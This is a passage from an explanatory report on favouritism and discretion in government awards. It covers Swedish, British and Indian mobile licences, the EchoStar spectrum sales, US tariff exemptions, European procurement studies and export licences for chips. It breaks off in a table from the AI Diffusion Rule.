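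The winners had each promised to cover 8,860,000 people by the end of 2003. Orange asked for three more years, and PTS refused. Vodafone, which had taken over Europolitan, asked for two and blamed trouble with building permits, RCR Wireless News reported. Orange then decided not to build a network. In January 2004 it agreed to sell its licence to the company jointly owned by Tele2 and Telia's successor, according to RCR Wireless News' *Swedish 3G license holder takes on second license* (2004).

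When the original period ended, the three remaining operators covered between 66 and 74 percent of the people they had promised to reach. They had asked PTS to move the final deadline to the end of 2007, citing environmental and cultural concerns rather than money, according to Mobile Europe's *Want a deadline extension and lower signal strengths*. They finished between December 2006 and June 2007, taking about twice as long as agreed. Larsson shows that PTS could have fined them but imposed no sanctions. The operators blamed slow municipal permits, but permit records do not explain the missing coverage in some areas. The delay made the promise easier to keep, because Sweden's urban population grew in the meantime and operators could leave out more of the expensive rural north.

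Telia announced on 1 December that the network it shared with Tele2 now reached 8,860,000 people, making it the first to meet the target. PTS had rejected Telia because its planned network looked inadequate. Meeting the target does not prove PTS was wrong, because Telia had dropped its own cheaper plan and was now building to meet Tele2's promises.

Telenordia has stronger grounds for complaint. It lost because it promised to reach only 98 percent of Swedes by a date when, as it turned out, no winner had reached 75 percent. Nobody knows whether Telenordia would have kept its promise, but PTS held a two-point difference in promised coverage against it and then excused much larger shortfalls by the winners. American applicants for television stations had learned to promise ambitious programmes because they, too, could win with promises and be excused for not keeping them.

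Sweden now auctions its frequencies. In 2023 Telia, HI3G and Net4Mobility each bought an equal share of the main 3G band for about 190 million kronor, according to PTS's *The auction in the 900 MHz, 2.1 GHz and 2.6 GHz bands*.

### Britain's reserved licence

Britain planned to auction four 3G licences. It already had four mobile operators with customers and masts, so a newcomer could expect to spend money on a bid and lose. When officials found room for a fifth licence, they reserved one for a newcomer and limited every bidder to a single licence. In the auction of March and April 2000, all four incumbents won licences, and the reserved one went to TIW, which was backed by the Hong Kong company Hutchison. Hutchison was also the majority owner of HI3G in Sweden.

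The British auction raised 650 euros per resident and the Swiss auction 20, although the licences were worth about the same. In *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, Klemperer (2001) blames poor design in some countries, which helped firms collude and failed to attract newcomers. Klemperer, an economist who helped design the British auction, also argues that it was efficient, meaning that the licences went to the firms with the highest combined valuations, because the four incumbents valued them most. A firm's valuation can include the value of keeping a rival out, but no incumbent could buy the licence reserved for a newcomer.

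Incumbents therefore did better in Britain's auction than in Sweden's contest, but two countries are too few for a general conclusion. Madden, Bohlin and colleagues (2014), in *Spectrum Licensing, Policy Instruments and Market Entry*, used a statistical model of entry into mobile markets to test whether newcomers were more likely to enter when a government held an auction instead of a beauty contest, offered more licences than there were incumbents, or gave newcomers concessions. They found that auctions and extra licences both made entry more likely. Concessions on the quantity of spectrum also helped, but price discounts did not.

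For 3G licences alone, auctions appear to have raised a newcomer's chance of winning only slightly, and neither kind of concession made a difference. The number of licences may matter more than how they are awarded. Many countries that held contests offered one more licence than they had incumbents, so at least one would go to a newcomer if officials awarded them all.

These results do not prove that contests favour incumbents. Officials might have chosen more incumbents because the incumbents had better proposals, and the research does not compare winning and losing proposals. Awarding a licence to a newcomer also does not guarantee a lasting competitor. Orange gave up in Sweden, and both newcomers that bought licences in the German auction gave up within a few years.

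### India's 122 licences

India awarded its 2008 mobile licences on a first-come, first-served basis. Officials still have discretion under this method, because they decide when to stop accepting applications and what an applicant must do to secure a place in the queue.

A mobile company needed a separate licence for each of India's 22 service areas. The price came from a 2001 auction, when the country had only a few million mobile subscribers, so by 2007 the licences were a bargain. In September 2007 the telecommunications department announced that it would accept applications until October 1. In January 2008 it said that it would consider only those received by September 25, which eliminated companies that had applied after that date but within the published deadline.

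The department also changed how it ordered the remaining queue. Applicants had expected their place to depend on when they applied, but the department called them to its offices at short notice and ranked them by how quickly they then met the conditions for a licence, including payment. Several applicants had bank drafts ready that day. Under this rule, a company that applied in September and had a draft ready because somebody had warned it would go ahead of one that applied in March but needed two days to arrange a draft, and could get frequencies before they ran out.

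The companies accused of benefiting were mostly newcomers. The department awarded only 16 of the 122 licences to Idea and Tata, which were already large operators, and the other 106 to companies that were new to mobile service or operated in a small part of the country. The best-known beneficiaries were Swan, a new company, and Unitech, whose main business was property. Both soon sold large stakes to foreign telephone companies. Officials can therefore favour particular firms without favouring incumbents.

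In 2010 India's national auditor estimated that the government had lost as much as 1.76 trillion rupees, then about $39 billion, on licences issued in January 2008. The auditor based that figure on prices from a 3G auction in 2010, which came more than two years later and covered different frequencies. Other methods in the same audit gave less than half as much. Ministers replied that there was no real loss, because the government had deliberately kept licences cheap to make telephone calls affordable. The highest estimate is a poor guide to what bidders would have paid in 2008, but the ministers' argument does not explain why the department moved the cut-off date.

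The Centre for Public Interest Litigation, a campaign group, was among those who took the case to India's Supreme Court. The judges considered, among other questions, whether the telecommunications minister, A. Raja, had changed the procedure "with a view to favour some of the applicants" (Singhvi, 2012). On February 2, 2012, the Court cancelled all 122 licences. It called the awards "totally arbitrary and unconstitutional" and imposed fines of 50 million rupees each on three companies that had sold shares after getting licences, according to PTI's *SC scraps 122 2G spectrum licences granted under Raja's tenure* (2012).

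*Supreme Court Cancels 122 Telecom Licenses With Good Intentions* (2012), a summary by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, reports that the Court also criticised the first-come-first-served policy itself. This criticism left the government unsure whether it had to auction every natural resource. Later that year, in reply to questions from India's president, the Supreme Court of India (2012) said that other methods could be lawful but that judges would strike down one that was patently unfair.

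The cancellation was expensive for the licence holders. Loop Telecom lost 21 licences and asked for a refund of 14.5 billion rupees in entry fees and interest, which the Court refused in 2022.

Criminal prosecutors had less success. In December 2017 a special court acquitted Raja and the other defendants because the prosecution had not proved its case. The Delhi High Court agreed in 2024 to hear an appeal. The acquittals do not contradict the 2012 ruling, because the Supreme Court decided whether the procedure was fair, while the criminal court decided whether particular people had committed crimes. The procedure involved favouritism even if nobody took a bribe, because two companies with identical applications could get opposite results if one applied on September 25 and the other on September 26, under a cut-off that neither could have known about.

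### Satellite internet in India

India's next dispute was over frequencies for satellite internet. Established operators, led by Reliance Jio, wanted the government to auction them. They had bought their own frequencies at auction and thought a competing service should have to do the same. Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, wanted administrative assignment, in which the government grants frequencies for a set charge. Several satellite systems can share frequencies if their operators coordinate, so the government does not have to choose just one.

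In 2023, India's Parliament passed a law that put satellite services on a list for administrative assignment, but the price of the spectrum remained undecided. In May 2025 the telecommunications regulator recommended a charge of 4 percent of annual revenue, while Starlink and Amazon's satellite business had asked for less than 1 percent. The telecommunications department preferred 5 percent, according to The Pioneer's *DCC approves TRAI's satcom spectrum recommendations* (2026).

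The regulator also proposed an extra charge of 500 rupees a year for each urban customer. This would protect mobile operators in the cities, though probably not by much, because a satellite system could serve only 10,000 to 20,000 connections in an area like Delhi, which needs about 5 million.

Business Standard's *DoT clears the decks for satellite broadband services in India* (2026) reported that the department's highest decision-making body approved most of these terms on September 3, 2026, but that companies still needed Cabinet approval of the terms and a security clearance before they could sell service. In late October, Starlink had held its Indian licence for sixteen months and still had no paying customers in the country, according to Patel's *Musk's outbursts explained* (2026).

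Musk blamed "certain oligarchs" and asked whether Mukesh Ambani, who controls Reliance, was "the real boss of India". The communications ministry called any suggestion of selective treatment "baseless and misconceived" (Singh, *Musk questions Ambani's clout, Centre hits back*, 2026). It said that Starlink and the satellite ventures of Reliance Jio and Bharti, the group behind the mobile operator Airtel, were at roughly the same stage and were all waiting for security assessments. Government sources added that Starlink had been the last to apply and to submit proof of compliance (Open Magazine, *India Welcomes All Satcom Players; Starlink Last to Apply and Submit Compliance*, 2026). As of October 26, nobody had publicly provided evidence for Musk's accusation (IANS, *Satcom players at same regulatory stage in India, spectrum pricing decision close*, 2026).

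The public evidence so far supports the government, because Ambani's own satellite venture is waiting too. But Reliance and Bharti, unlike Starlink, earn mobile revenue in India while they wait, so a general delay could help them even if officials treat all three applications alike. This gives the two companies a possible motive, but it is not evidence that they caused the delay.

### EchoStar's licences

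In the United States, Congress let the FCC's general authority to hold auctions expire in March 2023 and restored it in July 2025. For most of that time, the FCC could not have auctioned a licence it had taken back from a company that failed to use it. An auction that ended in June 2026 raised $3.57 billion, according to SatNews' *$3.57 Billion Milestone* (2026).

EchoStar, the owner of Dish and Boost Mobile, held licences with strict written construction requirements. For the frequencies it later sold to SpaceX, it had to offer service to at least 70 or 75 percent of the population in each licence area, depending on the band. If it missed the final deadline, the licence for that area would end automatically and the company could never regain it. When T-Mobile bought Sprint, which reduced the number of national mobile operators, EchoStar also promised to build a 5G network. In 2024 the FCC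 extended some of EchoStar's deadlines in return for faster construction elsewhere.

SpaceX complained that Dish "barely uses" some of its frequencies. The FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to the extension, opened an inquiry in May 2025 and threatened to revoke licences. EchoStar maintained that it had met its obligations. Within weeks it withheld interest payments of about $326 million and $183 million, blaming uncertainty over the inquiry. It made both before the end of June. It agreed to sell frequencies to AT&T for $23 billion in August and others to SpaceX for $17 billion in September. Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026) concluded that Carr had "essentially forced" the sales.

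The FCC approved both sales on May 12, 2026. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on the SpaceX sale, the agency reasoned that companies had underused these frequencies for more than a decade. SpaceX planned to connect ordinary phones directly to satellites. This would reach places without masts and might eventually create a new competitor for the big mobile operators. The legal test was still the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", almost the same wording as in the Radio Act of 1927.

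The FCC also waived the construction rule for SpaceX. The company argued that satellites and ground stations cannot use the same frequencies in the same place, so the rule would have undermined its network. The FCC set new construction milestones instead, based on commitments that SpaceX submitted on the day of the approval. The Rural Wireless Association, which represents small carriers, and Liberty Latin America, a telecommunications company, objected. Two years earlier, the FCC had decided that satellite coverage could not count toward a requirement to build on the ground. The association argued that the FCC should change that policy through a public rule-making proceeding. SpaceX answered that nobody in 2024 could have foreseen how quickly satellite phone service would improve.

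The waiver makes technical sense, but it relaxed rules for SpaceX that had put EchoStar at risk of losing its licences for doing too little. EchoStar had announced its own satellites for the same kind of service in August 2025 and dropped the plan when it sold to SpaceX. One test for favouritism is whether the FCC would have given EchoStar the same waiver. It might reasonably have refused, since SpaceX was already running a satellite phone service with T-Mobile and had a record of launching satellites on time. The FCC did not compare the two companies in this way, and the law forbids it to consider whether a different buyer would serve the public better.

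The FCC could instead have tried to revoke the licences and auction them once it regained its auction authority. Smaller carriers could then have bid, and the money would have gone to the Treasury. But EchoStar would probably have fought a revocation in court for years while the frequencies remained underused. The sales were faster, but they let EchoStar collect $40 billion for licences the FCC had threatened to take away.

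AT&T has completed its purchase of spectrum from EchoStar, according to Telecompaper's *AT&T completes spectrum buy from Echostar for USD 23 billion*. SpaceX expects to receive its licences from a trust around November 30, 2027. The FCC made EchoStar set aside $2.4 billion for claims arising from the network it was abandoning. EchoStar's subsidiary DISH Wireless filed for bankruptcy on June 30, 2026. Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment* reported that a federal judge released Dish from its promise to build a nationwide 5G network.

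SpaceX has since agreed to buy more frequencies, worth $8 billion, to improve its indoor coverage, Oberoi (2026) reported in *Starlink Mobile's latest move could spell trouble for the big three carriers*. The FCC opened the purchase for public comment on November 11, 2026, according to Baldock (2026) in *FCC accepts SpaceX application to acquire 800MHz spectrum*.

### When criteria bind officials

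Precise wording alone did not bind officials in any of these cases. Sweden's points system limited the regulator, PTS, when it chose the winners, because a losing applicant could recalculate the scores and challenge a mistake in court. India's first-come, first-served system had no such check until petitioners persuaded judges to review it, and by then companies had spent four years building businesses on the licences.

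Written criteria constrained officials least after licences had been awarded. By 2004 the companies that had won licences in Sweden wanted more time to build their networks, while the regulator, PTS, wanted the networks finished. Telia, the most powerful losing applicant, had by then joined one of the winners. Revoking a licence would have punished customers as well as the company. The FCC faced a similar problem with EchoStar. Even when a licence terminates automatically after a missed deadline, officials can extend the deadline beforehand or waive the rule for a new owner.

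A government can make an applicant's promise more credible by setting in advance the penalty for breaking it. Suppose each Swedish licence winner had deposited 1 billion kronor and agreed to forfeit it in proportion to the share of promised customers it failed to reach. An operator that reached 70 percent of them would have lost 300 million kronor and kept its licence. PTS would not have had to choose between revoking the licence and doing nothing, and an applicant that doubted it could reach the last 2 percent would have had a reason to say so. However, deposits favour companies with spare cash. Officials could also still waive the penalty, so rivals would need the right to challenge a waiver in court.

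## Measuring favouritism in tariff exemptions and public contracts, 2018 to 2025

Governments decide thousands of similar requests for tariff exemptions and bids for public contracts, and publish many of the results. Economists have matched those results with records of donations and political ties to test whether connected firms do better than their cases deserve.

### What a gap in approval rates can hide

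In a hypothetical example, 200 applicants have political connections and 800 do not. Officials approve 60 of the connected applicants (30 percent) and 120 of the others (15 percent). Connected applicants succeed twice as often, but officials may still have treated all applicants alike.

| | Strong cases | Approved | Weak cases | Approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
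| Others | 100 | 50 (50%) | 700 | 70 (10%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |

Half of the connected applicants have strong cases, compared with one in eight of the others. This difference could easily arise without favouritism, because a firm that can afford a lobbyist can also afford a good trade lawyer, who will improve its application or advise it not to file a hopeless one.

Equal approval rates can be just as misleading. If all 200 connected applicants had weak cases and 30 of them succeeded, both groups would have an approval rate of 15 percent, even though weak cases would succeed 15 percent of the time with connections and 10 percent of the time without them.

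Outsiders can sort applications this way only if the published criteria define a strong case. A researcher can look up whether anyone makes a product outside China, but not whether it serves "the public interest".

A rough measure of an application's strength isn't enough to detect favouritism either. Suppose a researcher correctly labels four out of five strong applications and four out of five weak ones. Among the applications labelled strong, 42 percent of those from connected applicants succeed, compared with 25 percent of the others, even though officials favoured nobody. The gap arises because a much larger share of the unconnected applicants' applications are weak, so more of those labelled strong are mislabelled.

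Researchers also see only the firms that applied, and firms seldom apply when they expect a refusal. Suppose officials start approving 30 percent of the weak cases from connected firms, so that 40 percent of all connected applicants succeed. The 700 unconnected firms with weak cases decide that applying is a waste of money. The 100 unconnected firms that still apply all have strong cases, and half succeed. The agency's records now show a lower approval rate for connected firms than for unconnected ones, 40 percent against 50, even though officials have begun to favour connected firms. In an extreme case of this problem, nobody but the Johnsons applied for Austin's only VHF channel in 1952.

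### Exemptions from the tariffs on Chinese goods

In July 2018 the Trump administration began imposing new tariffs on imports from China. By September 2019 they covered almost all of the $550 billion of goods Americans bought from China each year, at an average rate of about 20 percent. An importer could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the President's trade agency, to exempt a product for a year. The USTR said it would consider whether the tariff would severely harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was strategically important to China. The USTR did not assign weights to these factors, and it alone decided how to apply them.

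In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2024), Fotak, Lee and colleagues collected 52,747 tariff exemption requests and kept the 7,015 that came from publicly traded companies with complete data. The US Trade Representative approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6 percent. The average company filed about 19 requests, so the sample covers only about 360 companies.

Fotak and his co-authors recorded each company's lobbying spending and the donations of its political action committee, a fund that passes money from employees and other associates to candidates. They used figures from the 2016 elections, when few companies could have foreseen the tariffs, so companies probably did not donate in order to escape them.

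Fotak and colleagues reported in ProMarket that companies with approved tariff exemption requests had given Republicans, who controlled the administration, an average of $3.80 for every $1 million of assets, while companies with rejected requests had given $1.70. Average donations to Democrats were $0.31 per $1 million of assets for companies with approved requests and $0.57 for those with rejected ones.

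These averages have the same weakness as the 30 and 15 percent in the invented example. The economists therefore used a probit model, which estimates how much each characteristic changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. They accounted for the company's size, profits, research spending and industry, the broad product type, and the stage of the programme at which the company applied. The table gives the estimated effects of having a substitute available and of a one-standard-deviation increase. The standard deviation is a common measure of how widely companies differ.

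| Characteristic of the request | Change in the chance of approval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans higher by about $6 per $1 million of assets | +3.9 |
| Donations to Democrats higher by about $1.75 per $1 million of assets | −3.4 |
| Lobbying higher by about $10 per $1 million of assets | +2.2 |
| Substitute available outside China | −3.3 |

These effects are large relative to the base rate of 14.6 percent, but they do not mean that politics decided most cases. Fotak and his co-authors estimated that the USTR would have approved about 930 requests without any political spending, 94 fewer than it did. Politics probably changed more than 94 decisions, because that figure is the number of approvals caused by donations minus the number of refusals caused by them.

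Company size made no clear difference once the model included donations and the stated criteria. Among listed companies, the apparent advantage therefore went to the President's political allies rather than to big firms in general. The sample cannot be used to determine how small private importers fared compared with either group.

### How well the researchers could measure a strong case

The study is weakest in its treatment of merit, partly because the USTR's criteria were vague. A product counted as strategically important if it fell under "Made in China 2025", a Chinese industrial plan that covers fields such as robotics and aerospace, but there was no official list of products. Almost no applicant admitted that its product was covered, and many left the question blank, so Fotak and his co-authors used a list from a newspaper instead.

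Their results for this criterion are hard to believe. They estimated that a product's presence on the list lowered a request's chance of approval by 67 percentage points, and explained that the USTR "virtually never approved" such requests. Yet by their own figures, 62 percent of approved requests were for listed products, compared with 35 percent of rejected ones. The approval rate was therefore about 23 percent for listed products and 9 percent for the rest.

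The problem does not seem to explain the findings about donations, which hardly change when the model leaves out the stated criteria. But because of it, the main model controls for merit only roughly, which can leave a false gap.

A better test compares 1,836 requests from companies that sought exemptions under the same ten-digit product code and received different answers. Companies that had given more to Democrats still did clearly worse. Companies that had given more to Republicans or spent more on lobbying did better, though the evidence for this was statistically weaker. This comes close to the definition of favouritism, because the requests were about equally strong, judged by the scheme's purpose. They may not have been identical, since one code can cover products of different sizes and materials, and the USTR could tell these apart.

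An exemption under the programme applied to every importer of the same product. This limited the value of a favour, because a donor that won an exemption also freed its competitors from the tariff. A company could reduce this effect by describing its product narrowly. The rule also gave companies a reason not to apply if they thought a rival would.

### Donations or information

Companies defend lobbying as a way to give officials information they need. A factory manager may know that no supplier in Vietnam can make a certain valve, and telling an official this gives the official a good reason to approve a tariff exemption. If connected companies succeed only because they explain their requests better, officials are not favouring them.

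Fotak and colleagues accept that this explanation fits their result for lobbying. But a donation to a Democratic senator gives the USTR no information about the product, so it should not harm a request unless officials care whom the company supports.

The estimated penalty for giving to Democrats is less secure than the reward for giving to Republicans. When the model leaves out donations to Republicans, the penalty shrinks by more than half and is no longer statistically significant. A reasonable explanation is that about three-quarters of the requests from donors came from companies that gave to both parties, so a model with only Democratic donations mixes the penalty with the reward. The average company that gave to both still gained overall. The penalty appears when comparing companies that gave similar amounts to Republicans but different amounts to Democrats, and also in a sample limited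 to donors.

The economists tested whether officials might instead have been protecting Republican states from Chinese retaliation, industries that happen to support Republicans, or companies with many workers. The pattern for the two parties remained when the economists excluded those states and industries and accounted for employment, but the effect of lobbying became too uncertain to distinguish from zero in several of these tests.

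Companies with political action committees may differ from other companies in unmeasured ways. To address this, an earlier version of the study, *Selling Indulgences* (2021), used voter turnout in each state to predict which companies would have a committee, and the main findings held. This method works only if turnout has no connection with exemptions except through the committees, which nobody can fully verify.

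Companies also did better at getting exemptions if they hired lobbyists who had worked in the Trump administration or later joined it. But donations to Trump's inauguration made no difference. If officials were simply selling exemptions, one would expect a gift so closely tied to the President to help.

An approval raised the median company's market value by about $51 million. Share prices rose by about 2 percent over five days for approved companies whose donations had leaned less toward Republicans, but did not rise for those whose donations had leaned more. A likely reason is that investors already expected the Republican donors to win approval.

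Together, these tests are fairly strong evidence that party loyalty affected decisions, though not of who arranged it or how. The data come from one programme under one administration and leave out companies that never applied. If companies that supported Democrats expected to lose and submitted only their strongest cases, the true penalty was larger than the estimate.

### Steel and aluminium

In March 2018 the administration also imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium. The Commerce Department handled exemption requests, posting each one online and inviting objections. Its Inspector General, who investigates misconduct in the department, oversaw the process.

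Fotak and his co-authors studied 14,671 of these requests and found no significant effect of donations or lobbying. The Commerce Department approved 89 percent of them. Requests were more likely to be approved if nobody in the United States made the product, and much less likely if anyone objected. The steel and aluminium model scored 0.73 on a common measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, while the Chinese tariff model scored about 0.25. The Commerce Department's decisions were therefore far easier to predict from a few published facts than the USTR's.

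Fotak and colleagues attribute the difference to greater openness and oversight. They may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence. The companies in the steel and aluminium sample had given Republicans an average of 14 cents for every $1 million of assets, compared with $2 in the other sample. With so little variation in donations, the test could hardly detect an effect. The estimated effect of each dollar was about as large as in the Chinese tariff programme, and in the same direction for both parties, but too imprecise to rule out zero. Estimates from different models are not strictly comparable, but these give no reason to think donations mattered less.

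The two programmes also had different officials, criteria and approval rates. Approval rates matter because an agency that approves nine requests in ten has little room to favour its friends, most of whom would be approved anyway. Two programmes are not enough to separate the effect of an Inspector General from the effects of these other differences.

Official audits also give a less favourable picture of the steel and aluminium process. In a September 2020 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 106,000 requests. The 89 percent approval rate excludes about 19,000 of these, which the Commerce Department had rejected as incomplete or wrong. In 2019 the department's Inspector General warned in the title of an alert that some officials' communications "suggest improper influence" in the review of requests. Oversight may have discouraged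 favours, but the Inspector General evidently did not think it had ruled them out.

The right to object could help incumbents. An American steelmaker that wanted to keep foreign steel expensive could object to a customer's request for an exemption. The objection would often be legitimate, since domestic supply was a proper reason to refuse. But a steelmaker could also exaggerate what it could produce, and a test based on donations would not detect this.

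### Hungarian contracts below the legal limit

Studies of public contracts can avoid some of the difficulty of judging merit. Many governments let officials invite a few firms to bid on contracts below a legal value limit, but require an open auction above it. Contracts just below and just above the limit should otherwise be much alike, so if prices or winners change abruptly there, discretion is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design, and it fails if officials can choose which side of the limit a contract falls on.

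In Hungary, a 2011 reform allowed agencies to invite at least three firms, instead of holding an open auction, for purchases worth less than 25 million forints (about $90,000). Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, examined about 51,000 non-construction contracts from 2009 to 2014. After the reform, a large cluster of contracts appeared just below 25 million forints, where there had been none before. The cluster was larger when a politically connected firm was among the bidders. Agencies seem to have made their purchases smaller rather than split them into several contracts, since the cluster remained when Szucs combined each agency's contracts with the same firm in the same year.

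A simple comparison at the limit therefore mixes the effect of discretion with differences between the agencies that wanted it and those that did not. Szucs used contracts from before the reform to separate the two. Below the limit, agencies could easily avoid an auction. Those that tended to pick weaker firms switched to invitations, so the remaining auctions went to noticeably more productive firms than before. Far above the limit, agencies could avoid an auction only by buying much less, and the winners changed little. Szucs used this difference to estimate how much of the gap came from the agencies' own choices.

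| Method | Effect of discretion on price | Effect on the winner's productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison at the limit | +9% | −32% |
| Correction for which agencies chose discretion | +8% | −12% |
| Full model of the agencies' choices | +6% | −10% |

Price here means the winning bid relative to the agency's own estimate, and productivity means how much a firm produced from its workers and capital in the years before the reform. The correction removes most of the apparent loss of productivity but little of the rise in price. The 12 percent figure is also imprecise, and the data are consistent with an effect close to zero.

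Szucs had information on political ties for the 500 firms with the most revenue from public contracts. When at least one connected firm was bidding, a connected firm was 28 percentage points more likely to win under discretion. Szucs warns against treating this simple comparison as the effect of discretion. The full model offers better evidence. By its estimate, agencies would give up 25 percentage points more of a contract's value to gain discretion when a connected firm was bidding than when none was. A public buyer who only wanted to avoid paperwork would have no reason to value discretion more when a connected firm was bidding.

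The published article *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024) concludes that discretion benefited firms connected to the party in national government. Discretion did not obviously benefit incumbents, meaning firms that had already won contracts from the same agency for the same kind of product. They received 34 percent of the high-discretion contracts and 44 percent of the others. These percentages are not adjusted for contract size, and the high-discretion contracts were smaller, so they may have attracted different bidders.

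Szucs's 2017 simulations supported keeping some discretion in Hungary but lowering the limit under which agencies could buy without an auction. The best limit was about 6 million forints, roughly a quarter of the actual one. A low limit has the unexpected benefit of shrinking what are probably some of the worst contracts, because the agencies most eager to avoid auctions make their purchases smaller to get under it.

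### Why the results from Italy differ

Two groups of economists studied discretion in Italian public works and reached quite different conclusions. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2021) examined municipal works from 2009 to 2013, a period in which a reform gave officials more discretion. Politically connected firms, defined as those with a local politician among their administrators or shareholders, then won a larger share of contracts, and the average winner was less productive.

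Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, compared public works on either side of a limit above which officials had to hold open auctions. Discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but the results were no worse and may have been better. The effects of discretion remained after the researchers accounted for location, corruption and social capital (roughly, how much people trust and cooperate with one another).

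Both findings can be true, partly because the economists measured different things. A firm may win repeatedly because it has connections in the town hall or because it finished its last school on time. A builder with a poor record can still win an open auction by bidding lowest, but officials who choose which firms to invite can exclude that builder.

Suppose a builder can save €40,000 by using cheap materials. In an open auction, it loses no future work by doing so. But if officials choose who may bid, they can stop inviting the builder. If it expects €15,000 of profit from each of the next four jobs, it would lose €60,000. Discretion then gives builders a reason to do good work, and officials will rightly prefer firms they know. But it also lets a dishonest official leave out a better builder.

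Baltrunaite and colleagues found that the harmful effects of discretion were concentrated among lower-quality agencies. In VoxEU's *Public procurement*, they suggested that governments could require competence and integrity from officials before giving them more discretion, and make them disclose enough for others to hold them to account. Hoekman and Taş (2023), in *Discretion and Public Procurement Outcomes*, compared 33 European countries and found no association between legal limits on discretion and average procurement costs. This result would be consistent with discretion having no effect, or with its benefits in good agencies roughly offsetting its harms in bad ones.

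National politics may explain part of the contrast between Hungary and countries where discretion does less harm. In *Grand corruption and government change*, Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas studied how public contracts shifted when governments changed. They estimated that politically favoured companies held 50 to 60 percent of the market for central government contracts in Hungary, compared with 10 percent in Britain.

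Evidence from the Czech Republic also suggests that discretion does the most harm when combined with political ties. Titl (2018) found that the link between donations and contracts depended on how much discretion politicians had over the procedure. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, studied construction contracts after the country changed its legal limits in 2012 and 2016. Prices fell when the government reduced discretion and did not change when it expanded discretion. Efficiency did not improve where the winners had political connections. In Bulgaria, Fazekas, Poltoratskaya and colleagues (2024) found that connected firms were 18 to 32 percent more likely to win contracts. On its own, that gap could reflect better bids as well as favours.

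In Hungary, officials could choose whether to use discretion, and those who did tended to be the ones who picked weaker firms anyway. Even where discretion works well on average, a government that makes it optional for every agency therefore has reason to be cautious, because the agencies that use it may not be typical.

### From contracts to licences

A tariff exemption is much like a licence. A company asks permission to do something, the agency considers published factors, and approving one request does not force it to refuse another. A public contract is less like a licence, because the government is a customer and usually picks one winner. Evidence of favouritism in contracts is therefore more relevant to broadcasting or mobile licences, where applicants compete for a limited number, than to most export licences.

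Discretion could do more harm in licensing than in purchasing. An agency that overpays for printers has less money for everything else, so even a careless official has some reason to look for a good price. Licensing the worse of two applicants costs the agency nothing. The sums can also be much larger. The Hungarian limit was about $90,000, while a single tariff exemption was worth about $51 million to the median company. The theory of regulatory capture predicts that companies will try harder to influence officials when they have more to gain.

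The advantage of discretion that Coviello and his co-authors may have found depends on repeated dealings. An exporter that misuses one licence can expect trouble getting the next, so officials who remember its conduct may make better decisions than they would by following a simple rule. National mobile licences come up so rarely that a winner has little reason to worry about the next one. Sweden's regulator, for instance, excused the winners of its 3G licences for missing their promises, and it had no further 3G round in which to count this against them.

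Researchers may also mistake a sound refusal for an arbitrary one when an official refuses an export because of secret national security intelligence about the buyer. If such refusals fell mostly on small or new firms, honest decisions would look like favouritism toward incumbents.

Researchers could test the tariff programme for favouritism, even imperfectly, only because the USTR published each request with the applicant's name, the product code and the decision. They have no comparable records for export licences, because the applications are confidential.

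## Export licences for chips, 2019 to 2026

Congress can obtain export records that BIS keeps confidential, and sometimes publishes them. In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. In 2019 BIS had added Huawei to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. The requirement for Huawei covered almost every American product, and officials were supposed to start from a presumption of denial.

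BIS received 169 applications involving Huawei between November 9, 2020, and April 20, 2021. It approved 113 of them, or 67 percent, for sales worth up to about $61 billion, and denied only two. It returned 48 without a decision, and its breakdown does not account for the other six. The law firm Foley Hoag, writing on Mondaq, thought that the applicants in the returned cases had probably left out information or withdrawn after sensing opposition. A withdrawal in the face of opposition is a refusal in practice, but BIS does not count it as a denial. BIS approved a larger share of applications to export to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, granting 188 of 206.

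Exporters could therefore learn little about their chances from the published presumption. But 105 of the 113 approvals were for goods that typically need no licence for China, so the approval rate does not show that BIS was freely licensing advanced technology. Exporters also chose which applications to file, and probably filed the ones they expected to win. BIS complained that an "arbitrary snapshot in time" could politicise licensing and misrepresent decisions made by four departments. It added that in many cases Huawei was not the final user of the product. The published breakdown sorts applications by product type, not by applicant, so it cannot show whether large exporters did better than small ones.

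The reported treatment of two American chipmakers comes closer to a test of favouritism, because both wanted to sell similar laptop processors to Huawei. Intel held a licence to do so. Its smaller rival AMD applied for one in early 2021 and never got an answer, Reuters reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources.

However, Intel got its licence under the first Trump administration, and AMD applied after Biden took office. Biden's officials may have wanted to stop new sales to Huawei without cancelling existing licences. That policy would still have given Intel an advantage based on when it applied, which has no bearing on the risk of supplying Huawei, even if nobody at BIS preferred Intel. Nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is right. BIS must give reasons when it denies an application, but it never denied AMD's, so AMD had no reasons to dispute.

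### A worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration published detailed criteria for exporting AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, applied worldwide. It measured chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for AI work, scores about 15,800.

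The rule divided the world into three groups.

| Destination | Limit on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | No country limit |
| Most other countries | 790 million TPP for each country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
| China, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |

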